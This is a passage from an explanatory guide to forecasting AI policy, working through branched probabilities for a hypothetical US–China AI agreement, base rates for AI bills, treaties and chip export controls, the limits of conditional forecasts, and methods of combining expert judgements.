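- **Severe AI incident.** At least 100 people die, or damage exceeds $10 billion, in an event that two of three named news agencies attribute mainly to the actions of an AI system.
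- **Fast progress.** A named independent laboratory reports that an AI system can complete software projects that would take a skilled person a year.

If both happen, the incident takes precedence, so the branches can't overlap. Progress counts as slow if it fails the test for fast progress or if nobody manages to measure it.

| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of an agreement within it | Contribution |
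|---|---|---|---|
| Severe AI incident | 20% | 15% | 3.0 points |
| No incident, fast progress | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| No incident, slow progress | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points |
| Total | 100% | | 6.1% |

The forecast is therefore 6.1%, and almost half of it comes from the chance of an agreement after an incident, though an incident has only a one-in-five chance of happening. The higher figure after an incident reflects a common view. In its background research, CFG considers deep US–Chinese collaboration on AI unlikely if progress is slow, unless significant accidents or misuse prompt it. Leicht and Liao also expect governments to act once something has gone badly wrong. They all follow the same debate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An incident could also lead each government to blame the other, and even with a 15% chance of agreement, most incidents would produce none.

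If the two countries signed in early 2028 and an incident followed that autumn, the agreement would fall under "severe incident" in the table, although the incident could not have caused it. The arithmetic would still be valid, but a forecaster who wants the 15% to describe a reaction to an incident should count only incidents that happen before any signature.

Breaking the forecast down helps people find out why they disagree. Suppose a colleague puts the total at 10%. She may think an incident is much more likely, at about 55%, and agree with everything else. Or she may agree about incidents but expect governments to respond with an agreement about 35% of the time. An engineer could help settle the first disagreement, and a historian of arms control could help with the second.

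The breakdown also shows how the forecast should change as time passes. If 2027 ends without a severe incident, the chance of one by the end of 2028 falls from 20% to about 11%, assuming a steady risk. If the probabilities of the last two branches are then scaled up so that all the branches still add up to 100%, and nothing else changes, the total falls from 6.1% to about 5%.

### Why "the dialogue continues" is a bad condition

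Adding a condition about diplomacy, such as whether the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue is still meeting at the end of 2028, can introduce a problem that the arithmetic doesn't reveal. A forecaster might give the dialogue a 60% chance of continuing, and put the agreement at 9% if it does and 1.75% if it stops. The total is again 6.1%.

But the two governments decide whether the dialogue continues, largely for the same reasons that would lead them to sign an agreement. To estimate the 60%, the forecaster has to judge how much Washington and Beijing want to cooperate, which is the hard part of the original question. Stating the condition separately gives her no new evidence for that judgement.

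The more extreme condition "both governments finish negotiating a text" would almost settle whether they sign one, but estimating its probability is nearly the same task as forecasting the agreement.

A cancelled session of the dialogue would be a reason to lower the forecast, because it would be evidence about what the governments want. The dialogue is therefore an indicator to check as events unfold rather than a background condition. The gap between 9% and 1.75% doesn't measure the benefit of continuing the talks.

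### How much accuracy the conditions can add

The Brier score from the first section gives an upper limit on what background conditions can contribute. Let qᵢ be the probability of branch i and pᵢ the probability of the outcome within it. The overall probability is then

p = Σ qᵢpᵢ

Suppose that all these probabilities are correct. A forecaster who does not know which branch will hold says p, and her expected score is p(1 − p). In the example that is 0.061 × 0.939, or about 0.057. A forecaster who somehow knew the branch would say pᵢ instead, and her expected score would be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the branches, which is about 0.055. The difference between them is

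(p − p²) − (p − Σ qᵢpᵢ²) = Σ qᵢpᵢ² − p² = Σ qᵢ(pᵢ − p)²

This is the variance of the branch forecasts, the average squared distance between each branch's forecast and the overall one. With only two branches it is the value-of-information formula from the previous section. For the invented agreement it comes to

0.2 × (0.15 − 0.061)² + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.061)² + 0.3 × (0.02 − 0.061)² ≈ 0.002

Knowing the true branch would therefore improve the expected score of 0.057 by about 0.002, or roughly 4%. The gain is small because an agreement is unlikely in every branch. It would be much larger for an outcome with a 90% chance in one branch and 10% in another. If those branches were equally likely, knowing the true one would cut the expected score from 0.25 to 0.09.

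When the forecast is made, though, nobody knows which branch will hold, and listing the branches doesn't change that. A forecaster who reaches 6.1% by adding up branches gets the same score as one who guesses 6.1% directly, so branching helps only if it improves the forecaster's reasoning. For example, a forecaster who pictures a disaster and the summit that follows it might say 15% for the agreement overall. If she listed the branches, she would notice that 15% applies only to the disaster branch, which has a one-in-five chance. If 6.1% is right, the correction improves her expected score by (0.15 − 0.061)², or about 0.008, almost four times as much as knowing the true branch would.

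Branching can go wrong in the same way. Someone who would have said 6% without branches might think so hard about incidents that she gives them a 50% chance, which raises her total to 9.4%. The formula can't show which of these effects is more common in practice. Finding out whether the step improves measured accuracy takes experiments, which a later section covers.

### The Metaculus and Future of Life Institute workshop

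The most direct attempt to forecast AI policy under stated conditions was a two-day workshop in 2023, run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The workshop took place shortly after the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced AI. About 20 people took part, including Metaculus's professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy.

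The organisers began with four scenarios for the year 2030. In one, society has chosen to stop at systems only slightly better than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In another, an international organisation controls a single superintelligent system. Of the other two, one ends with a shrinking human population and one with human extinction. The specialists named and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers turned about twenty of the most important into forecasting questions. Small teams, each including at least one professional forecaster, answered these. The scenarios were used to generate questions. They do not serve as branches of a forecast, because they leave out many possible futures and the published results include no probabilities for them.

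Most of the questions were about how likely a policy was if a warning event happened, or how likely a later development was if a policy was in place. The table gives the median answers to three of these questions. An API is the interface through which software sends requests to an AI model, and the restrictions in the table would stop models from calling themselves. "Self-improvement" here means that AI agents built on language models improve the software around those models.

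| Outcome | Condition | If the condition holds | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US limits computing power for training by 2025 | A "moderate AI catastrophe" happens first | 30% | 10% |
| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions and export controls on AI models | 60% | 90% |

Participants thought the policies themselves were unlikely. They gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and both measures together 5%. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 on mutual transparency about large training runs, and a 15% chance that reporting of large training runs would be required by 2026. President Biden introduced such a requirement by executive order in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A single 15% event that happens is weak evidence about the forecasters'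 accuracy, but this one shows how fast a president can act without Congress.

The idea that a warning shot would make governments act came up throughout the workshop, and the rise from 10% to 30% shows it most clearly. But the condition behind that rise is weak. Metaculus defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that leads a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, and participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030. The definition also breaks the rule about external conditions, because the US government, whose policy the question was about, could satisfy part of it by making a statement.

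Only five or six people answered each question on average. The median of six answers is the midpoint between the third and fourth, so a single different participant could have moved it noticeably. Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". They are also slightly inconsistent. If the 30% and 10% are right, the participants' 15% chance of limits on computing power by 2027 implies at most a 25% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2025. Yet their 80% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, at a steady rate, implies about a third by the start of 2025. The mismatch is small, and the two questions about limits may have differed in wording, but recombining the branches would have exposed this kind of error on the day.

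### Why a conditional probability is not the effect of a policy

Metaculus concluded from the gap between 90% and 67% that anyone worried about self-improving agents should see API restrictions as potentially a "high impact intervention". That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the forecasts. A conditional probability describes futures in which a policy exists, and those may differ from other futures in many ways besides the policy.

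The same numbers can arise even if the policy has no effect. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, and the United States takes AI risk seriously in 190 of them. Companies are more careful in those futures, and agents improve themselves in 60% of them, compared with 95% of the other 810. API restrictions don't change either rate. The government adopts restrictions in 56 of the 190 serious futures and in 14 of the others.

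| | Futures | Serious about AI risk | Not serious | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With API restrictions | 70 | 56 | 14 | 67% |
| Without | 930 | 134 | 796 | 90% |

Restrictions exist in 7% of these futures, as the workshop's participants expected, and self-improvement is 23 percentage points less common where they do. But a lobbyist who got restrictions passed in a country that did not care about AI risk would not make self-improvement any less likely. Conversely, if governments restrict AI only when danger is already close, the futures with restrictions will be unusually dangerous, and the restrictions will look less effective than they are.

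This doesn't matter for pure prediction. Someone who learns that the restrictions have passed should move to 67% whatever the reason, because the news is evidence about what kind of future she is in. Someone deciding whether to pass them instead needs the probability of self-improvement if the policy were imposed and everything else stayed as it was. Statisticians write this as P(Y | do(X)) to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X).

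The wording of a question can bring the two numbers closer together. A forecaster can ask what happens if a bill passes Congress by one vote and what happens if it fails by one vote, rather than simply what happens if it passes. A country in which a bill narrowly passes is very similar to one in which it narrowly fails, so most of the difference between the two forecasts should come from the law. The forecasts are still guesses about cause and effect, and nobody can observe both results.

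This matters for the conditional questions that Sarma and colleagues recommend in their report for RAND, an American research organisation, because the scenarios they want forecasters to compare include investment, strategic and diplomatic ones. Governments choose diplomatic scenarios, so a question about one has to be causal. Sarma and colleagues also recommend using conditional questions together with scenario planning, and think senior officials will have to direct this because combining the two rarely happens by itself. The advice is sensible, but an official who asks for conditional forecasts and reads them as the effects of her choices could end up worse informed than before.

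The RAND report also has limits. It concerns the arrival of human-level AI rather than treaties or export rules, and its researchers say it is not a systematic review. Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it. The report's case for conditional questions rests on experience and argument, not on an experiment comparing officials who received such questions with officials who did not.

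### Using conditions without probabilities

Some planners list the external conditions carefully but refuse to say how likely each one is. The best-developed version of this approach is robust decision making, which RAND researchers use to look for plans that work acceptably across a wide range of futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the method is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

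The method is meant for deep uncertainty, in which the people involved don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. Analysts sort the problem into four parts, which *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* lists as external factors outside the decision-maker's control, the options open to her, the relationships that link them, and the measures by which she will judge the result. A computer model then runs each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the external factors, and the analysts look for what distinguishes the futures in which an option succeeds from those in which it fails.

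*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the main uncertainty was political. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress created a federal guarantee to bring them back. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it saved or cost taxpayers money. That depended on whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners after an attack. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office assumed it would pay them nothing, and found the guarantee would be expensive. RAND's team varied compensation from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. Only two factors mattered much, the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured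 losses Congress would cover. The guarantee, which Congress renewed, saved money over most of the range, and almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

The same four parts could describe a decision about AI. The last column of the table is an invented example, in which the British government considers paying for technology to verify a US–China agreement.

| Part | Terrorism insurance | Verifying an AI agreement |
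|---|---|---|
| External uncertainties | Attacks, insurers' behaviour, compensation by future Congresses | AI incidents, pace of progress, American and Chinese willingness to sign |
| Policy levers | Renew the guarantee or let it lapse | Pay for the technology now, later or never |
| Relationships | An economic model of attacks, insurance and compensation | How much sooner inspections could begin if the technology exists |
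| Measures | Cost to taxpayers, insurers and property owners | Months from signature to first inspection, money spent |

American and Chinese willingness is an external uncertainty here because Britain is making the decision. It could not be external in a forecast of the agreement itself.

Advocates of the method have proposed applying it to AI governance, mainly in posts on online forums. Their external uncertainties include the speed of capability gains, the number of secret AI laboratories and the public's willingness to push back. Their policy levers include licences, audits and chip tracking. They suggest modelling the relationships with simulations in which companies, regulators and the public each follow their own rules of behaviour. So far these are outlines, not working models, and the relationships are the weak point. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great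 Acceleration* (2025) names water, energy and coastal resilience as areas where its analysts use the method. Engineers in those fields can use tested models of rivers, grids and storms, but nobody has a comparable model of how the Chinese government would react to an American licensing rule. Thousands of simulated futures might therefore mostly repeat the modeller's assumptions.

CFG's scenarios apply a lighter version of the idea to AI, using written stories instead of a simulation. The team treated its nine parameters as yes-or-no conditions, considered all the combinations, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten scenarios and revised them with help from 20 experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry. The final set includes worlds in which progress stalls, a few companies dominate, or the United States and China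 race each other. In the "Diplomacy" scenarios, a major AI incident slows the growth of training runs. CFG decided against assigning likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to take each scenario seriously and discuss what might lead to it.

Counting scenarios doesn't supply the missing probabilities. A treaty isn't 20% likely just because two out of ten scenarios contain one. CFG, for example, left out futures with powerful, freely available AI models and no large-scale misuse. It said it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely.

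Lempert and colleagues make a reasonable case for planning this way. When people have to agree on a forecast before they can act, they may argue about it for years, or settle on one and choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. If they instead start with a plan and look for the conditions that would make it fail, they can sometimes agree on what to do while still disagreeing about the future.

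But a decision implies probabilities even if nobody states them. Suppose that the British verification programme would cost $100 million and be worth $1 billion if the United States and China signed an agreement. It would break even at a 10% chance of an agreement, so a government that cares only about expected value acts as if the chance is above 10% if it funds the programme and below 10% if it declines. Discarding a scenario as implausible also amounts to giving it a probability close to zero. Convergence Analysis, which favours scenario planning, concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then decide which scenarios are more likely.

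The reply is correct, but the planners still learn that they need to know only whether the probability is above or below 10%. Two officials who put it at 1% and 8% have no reason to argue. Robust decision making is a good way to find such thresholds, and a forecast can then show which side of the threshold the probability is probably on. In the worked example, the overall forecast of 6.1% is too low to justify the programme today. After a severe incident the forecast would be 15%, which would justify the programme if the technology could still be ready in time.

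Britain could therefore do the cheap preparatory work now and decide in advance to pay for the rest if an incident occurs. RAND simulated a plan of this type for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's original 25-year plan became too expensive in about 120 of the 200 simulated futures. That number fell to about 30 when the agency kept the same first steps but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if the gap grew too large.

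Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, using forecasts to organise contingency plans and observable events to trigger a reassessment. One trigger they suggest is an AI system that can complete several-week software projects without help. In a governance forecast, the tests that define the branches can also serve as triggers, since each already has a date and a source for checking the result.

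## Finding base rates for treaties, laws and export controls

The worked example in the previous section used invented probabilities for a US–China agreement, 15% after a severe incident and 2% to 5% otherwise. To replace them with base rates, a forecaster first has to decide which past cases count as similar.

### Building a reference class

A forecaster might ask whether the US government will withdraw or suspend its new controls on remote access to AI chips within a year of 19 November 2026, when they took effect. Before looking at any outcomes, she writes down the features that should matter, so that she can't pick the cases that suit her. She might list three: a government department can undo the measure without Congress, the measure hurts Chinese companies, and the US and China are negotiating over trade at the same time. She then collects every case with those features, including obscure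 ones and ones in which nothing happened.

A forecaster also needs a written rule for coding outcomes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Diffusion Rule therefore lasted four months or 22, depending on whether a public promise not to enforce it counts as withdrawal.

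Finally, the forecaster repeats the count with wider and narrower classes and compares the results. Freitas Groff (2023) did this in *AI Reference Classes* for the question of whether human-level AI will cause human extinction by 2070, and found that different ways of choosing and combining classes gave starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. When the spread is that wide, past cases give the forecaster very little guidance. If every class gave a probability between 5% and 10%, she wouldn't need to decide which one was right.

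### The 558 AI bills

A count already exists for AI bills in the US Congress. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) checked the data in *GPS-BENCH*, a benchmark for policy simulations described in a later section, against official records of 82,967 bills from the 114th Congress, which began in January 2015, through the 119th. Of these, 558 concerned AI, and 14 of the 558 became law, a base rate of 2.5%. If the bills were independent draws, chance alone would leave the true rate between about 1.5% and 4.2%. That range is too narrow because the count has other problems that add more uncertainty than chance does.

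The 119th Congress doesn't end until 3 January 2027, so many of the 558 bills could still become law. Counting these pending bills as failures makes the rate too low, but leaving them out makes it too high, because a bill can become law at any time during a Congress but fails for good only when that Congress ends. As an invented example, suppose 250 of the bills belong to the 119th Congress and two of those have become law so far.

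| Treatment of the 119th Congress | Laws | Bills | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count pending bills as failures | 14 | 558 | 2.5% |
| Leave out pending bills, keep the two laws | 14 | 310 | 4.5% |
| Leave out the whole Congress | 12 | 308 | 3.9% |

The last row is the right one, since every bill in it has had its full chance.

Counting bills also understates how often policies become law, because members of Congress often introduce the same text in both chambers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists one such pair, H.R. 3447 and S. 1705, which would both require security mechanisms in chips. At most one of them needs to pass for the policy to become law, so even if it did, the count would be one bill passed out of two.

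AI provisions also pass inside larger bills. A House bill to create a National AI Initiative, introduced in March 2020, never became law by itself, so it counts as a failure in a simple tally of bills. But a version of it became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, when Congress overrode Trump's veto.

The defence act is a "must-pass" bill, which Congress has enacted every year for more than six decades, so the uncertain step for a clause attached to it is whether the clause stays in the final text. In 2025 the Senate added a requirement that chip exporters offer their products to American buyers first, but negotiators dropped it before the final vote. The 2.5% figure is of little use for such clauses, so a forecaster should instead calculate what share of past AI amendments to defence bills survived.

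Finally, a government can adopt a policy while the bill for it is still pending, as happened with remote access to chips. A forecaster who correctly gave the House's bill a low chance of becoming law could still have wrongly concluded that Chinese cloud customers' remote access would stay unregulated.

### Treaties, including the ones that failed

Treaties are rarer than bills, and failed ones are harder to find because nobody publishes a list of abandoned negotiations. The next table lists ten well-known attempts to control weapons or dangerous technologies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines several of them for lessons about AI.

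| Attempt | Talks began | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 1954 | 1956 | 1957 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 |
| START I (US and Soviet nuclear arsenals) | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 |
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
| START II | 1992 | 1993 | Never |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 | 1996 | Not yet |
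| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | 1946 | Never | Never |
| Inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention | 1995 | Never | Never |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | 2014 | Not yet | Not yet |

A forecaster who studies only the five treaties that took effect will overestimate how often and how quickly such agreements enter into force. Two of the five, the atomic energy statute and New START, were in force within four years of the first talks, a rate of 40%. Across all ten attempts, the rate is 20%. The five treaties took a median of five years from first talks to entry into force, but that figure leaves out the autonomous-weapons talks, which have gone on for twelve years.

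Even 20% is probably too high, because people tend to remember prominent failures like the Baruch Plan, an American proposal that the Soviet Union rejected, and forget proposals that never reached a negotiating table. Lists of lessons from history have the same bias. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, and many of them discuss the same few episodes. Some do study failure closely, including one that, as Hatz describes it, argues that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If that is right, a forecaster needs to consider mutual vulnerability when choosing cases, and has to judge whether the United States and China are vulnerable to each other on AI.

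Choosing a starting date also takes judgement. The chemical weapons convention could be counted from 1980, when a working group began meeting, or from 1984, the date of the first continuous draft. The choice matters more for autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, to spend two years drafting an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. This is one of the slowest cases in the table if counted from 2014, but it has only just begun if counted from the new mandate. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month before the conference. That majority was a weak guide to the outcome in Geneva because the forum there decides by consensus.

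The forecaster in the previous section's example needs the probability that the agreement is signed by the end of 2029. Half of the ten attempts reached signature within about three years of the first talks, but the United States and China haven't started negotiating a text that limits AI training. If she gives such talks a 10% chance of starting in 2027, her estimate is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, which is close to the invented total of 6.1%. The 10% deserves more scrutiny than the 50%, because it could easily be 3% or 25%, whereas adding another treaty to the table would hardly change the 50%.

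### How often chip rules change

Export controls have a longer record because officials revise them often. The series below combines the Congressional Research Service's timeline with Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) and law firms' notes on the latest rules. It leaves out routine additions of companies to blacklists.

| Date | Change | Direction |
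|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China | Start |
| Jan 2023 | Macau added | Tighter |
| Oct 2023 | Thresholds widened to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| Apr 2024 | Revision clarifies that the controls reach laptops containing such chips | Clarified |
| Oct 2024 | Easier exports to approved data centres abroad | Looser |
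| Dec 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Tighter |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; new checks on chip manufacturers' customers | Tighter |
| Apr 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule not enforced; licence required for chip-design software | Mixed |
| Jul 2025 | Software requirement dropped | Looser |
| Aug 2025 | H20 sales approved | Looser |
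| Sep 2025 | Affiliates Rule; Samsung and SK Hynix lose a special permission for Chinese plants | Tighter |
| Nov 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended | Looser |
| Jan 2026 | H200 applications reviewed case by case | Looser |
| Nov 2026 | Controls on remote access | Tighter |

The Affiliates Rule extends export restrictions to foreign companies that blacklisted firms own by half or more. It covers all goods, not only chips.

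The series has changes in 14 of the 50 months after the original rule, or about 3.4 a year. The government also abandoned or suspended four restrictions within a year of imposing them: the Diffusion Rule, the software requirement, the H20 requirement and the Affiliates Rule. That is just under one a year. Most observers would agree on those four, but a stricter coder could leave out the H20 requirement, because Nvidia still needed a licence, which it then received.

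The forecaster's series for the remote-access controls contains ten earlier restrictions if she counts the two measures of January 2025 separately and does the same for September.

| Class | Dropped or suspended within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten restrictions | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| The four from before 2025 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| The six from 2025 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| The four from Trump's second administration | 3 of 4 | 75% |

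The current administration will make the decision, so the later classes fit better. But it gave up the software requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets, and suspended the Affiliates Rule after a wider trade deal. The remote-access controls are harder to trade away because they followed a smuggling scandal and the House had already voted for similar ones. About 50% seems a reasonable starting figure, though there are too few cases to prefer it to 40%.

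### From a yearly rate to a deadline

Forecasters often have a rate per year and a question with a different deadline. If events arrive at a constant average rate λ per year, independently of one another, the probability of at least one within T years is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

To see why, divide the period into n short intervals, each with a chance λT/n of containing an event. The probability that all n pass without one is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals get shorter. The formula gives these probabilities for chip rules:

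| Event | λ | One month | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 3.36 | 24% | 57% | 97% |
| A recent restriction dropped or suspended | 0.96 | 8% | 21% | 62% |

Multiplying the rate by the time would give an 84% chance of a change within three months, and more than 300% within a year. This shortcut works only when the result is small, as with the 8%.

A constant rate is a bad model of the withdrawals, however, because all four fell within six months in 2025. If withdrawals had occurred at a steady rate over the 50 months, the chance of such a tight cluster would be less than 1%. They happened while the United States was bargaining with China, and the rate for the next three months depends on whether that bargaining continues. A forecaster could split the forecast into two branches, with and without active trade talks, and give each its own rate.

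A yearly rate is almost irrelevant to decisions that have a set date. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, the Commerce Department extended it to 10 January 2027, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) notes that the new date matches the end of the US–China trade truce. Nearly all the chance of a change therefore falls around that date. The forecast also depends on what happens if officials do nothing, which in this case is that the restrictions return automatically.

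The model also fails for treaties, but for a different reason. The rate of entry into force is zero at first and rises as governments complete the earlier stages. For example, a convention that needs four more ratifications and then a three-month wait cannot enter into force next week.

### Events that have never happened

The base rate for states ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention within two years is zero out of nine, but a forecast of 0% would be foolish. A common correction, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After s successes in n cases, the estimate is

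(s + 1)/(n + 2)

which for zero out of nine is 1/11, or 9%. The correction assumes that every underlying rate was equally plausible before the first case. It is also worth checking how high the true rate could be. Even if each state had a 28% chance of ratifying within two years, all nine would fail to do so about one time in twenty.

The same reasoning works for time. If an event hasn't happened in t years, and every yearly rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it happens in the next T years is T/(t + T). For a first binding US–China agreement on AI, the estimate depends mostly on the starting date. If we count from 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI, 70 years have passed without an agreement, and the chance for the next three years is 3/73, or 4%. If we count from November 2023, when both countries joined a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain,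 about three years have passed, and the chance is 3/6, or 50%.

Neither number is very reliable. The longer period includes decades when no government had a reason to negotiate about AI, and the shorter one contains so little evidence that the starting assumption determines the result. A better approach is usually to break the unprecedented event into steps that have precedents, such as the start of talks and the signature in the treaty estimate.

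### When no reference class exists

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have no valid basis. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement.

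They argue that past events, theory and judgement all fail as ways to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. No past event resembles it closely enough. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems and governments will behave. The remaining method is judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

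They add that a good track record can't settle who is right, because scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating small risks. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to rank the first forecaster higher by Brier score with 95% confidence. They also argue that governments owe an explanation to the people they impose burdens on, and that a numerical guess doesn't provide one.

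Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in October 2026 with a preface that limits its scope. They write in AI as Normal Technology that the problem is "specific to forecasts of AI x-risk [existential risk], not forecasting in general". They consider putting numbers on forecasts good practice, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

Their argument is much weaker for a first AI treaty. They concede that having no reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", and place geopolitical events between car accidents and extinction. They quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but an exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Similarly, parliaments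 would ratify the first AI treaty to enter into force by the procedures they use for other treaties.

Drawing questions from treaties and negotiations in general also makes it easier to score forecasters. If the true chance of each event is 6%, it takes about 250 independent questions to tell a forecaster who says 6% from one who says 12%, and forecasters can collect that many from this broader set.

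Their objection does apply to parts of a treaty forecast, such as the 15% chance of a US–China agreement after a severe AI incident. No such incident has happened yet, and the nearest precedents are nuclear and chemical accidents. Critics whom Hatz cites doubt that nuclear cases carry over, since AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and comes largely from private companies. The objection to extinction forecasts applies almost fully to questions about what governments will do once machines surpass humans at everything, because there are almost no precedents.

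Forecasters reply that people make claims about unprecedented events anyway, and that "unlikely" is no better founded than 5%. They also argue that changes in a forecast are informative. In mid-December 2021, while commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34%. The forecast reached 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This is a fair defence of forecasting wars and treaties, where forecasters can respond to evidence such as troop movements, draft texts and votes. It is a weaker defence of forecasting extinction, where Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hardly any evidence could change a forecaster's mind.

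The reply also does not refute their political point. A British official who wants $100 million for verification technology because of a 6% forecast should be able to say which part of it came from counting past treaties and which part came from someone's judgement about an incident that hasn't happened.

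## Collecting and combining forecasts from experts, forecasters, markets and AI systems

Much of a governance forecast depends on judgement because past cases offer limited guidance, and any one person's judgement has blind spots. A group usually forecasts better than one person because some of its members' errors cancel out. How much better depends on how the organiser collects and combines the forecasts.

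### From Delphi to IDEA

When experts meet to agree on a forecast, they tend to defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer separately. The coordinator then circulates the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts answer again. This repeats until the answers stop changing, traditionally near a consensus.

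The IDEA protocol is a newer variant of Delphi, named after its four steps:

1. Investigate: each participant studies the question and privately writes down a forecast with reasons.
2. Discuss: participants see one another's forecasts and talk through the differences with a facilitator.
3. Estimate: each participant privately makes a final forecast.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the final forecasts mathematically.

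Participants in an IDEA exercise don't have to agree. If one still estimates 10% and another 40% after an hour of discussion, their disagreement is useful information that a negotiated 25% would hide.

There is little evidence that either method works over long periods. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites only two studies that found Delphi accurate over decades, and describes IDEA as too new to judge. It also cites guidance that accuracy improves little as a group grows beyond six to 12 members.

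### Turning several forecasts into one

Suppose five people put the probability that G20 leaders will adopt the Manchester pact at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Four common methods of combining these invented forecasts give very different results.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 19.4% |
| Median | 10% |
| Average of log-odds | 11.9% |
| Average of log-odds, pushed away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 | 4.7% |

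When most forecasts are low, a few high ones can raise the mean a lot. Here, the forecaster who said 60% contributes 12 of the mean's 19.4 percentage points. The median is the middle forecast, so it would still be 10% if she had said 99%.

The third method converts each probability p into its log-odds,

L = ln(p/(1 − p))

which gives −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and 0.41 for the five forecasts. Their average is −2.00, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts it back to 11.9%. On this scale the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. Very confident forecasts therefore have a lot of influence. If the most sceptical forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 2%, the log-odds average would have fallen to 6.9%, while the mean would have dropped only to 19.0%. A single forecast of 0% would drag the log-odds average to zero whatever the others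 said, so organisers often set a minimum such as 1%.

The forecaster who gave 60% may have seen a draft of the pact or may have misread the question, and no formula can be used to determine which. The discussion step in IDEA gives the group a chance to find out before the forecasts are averaged.

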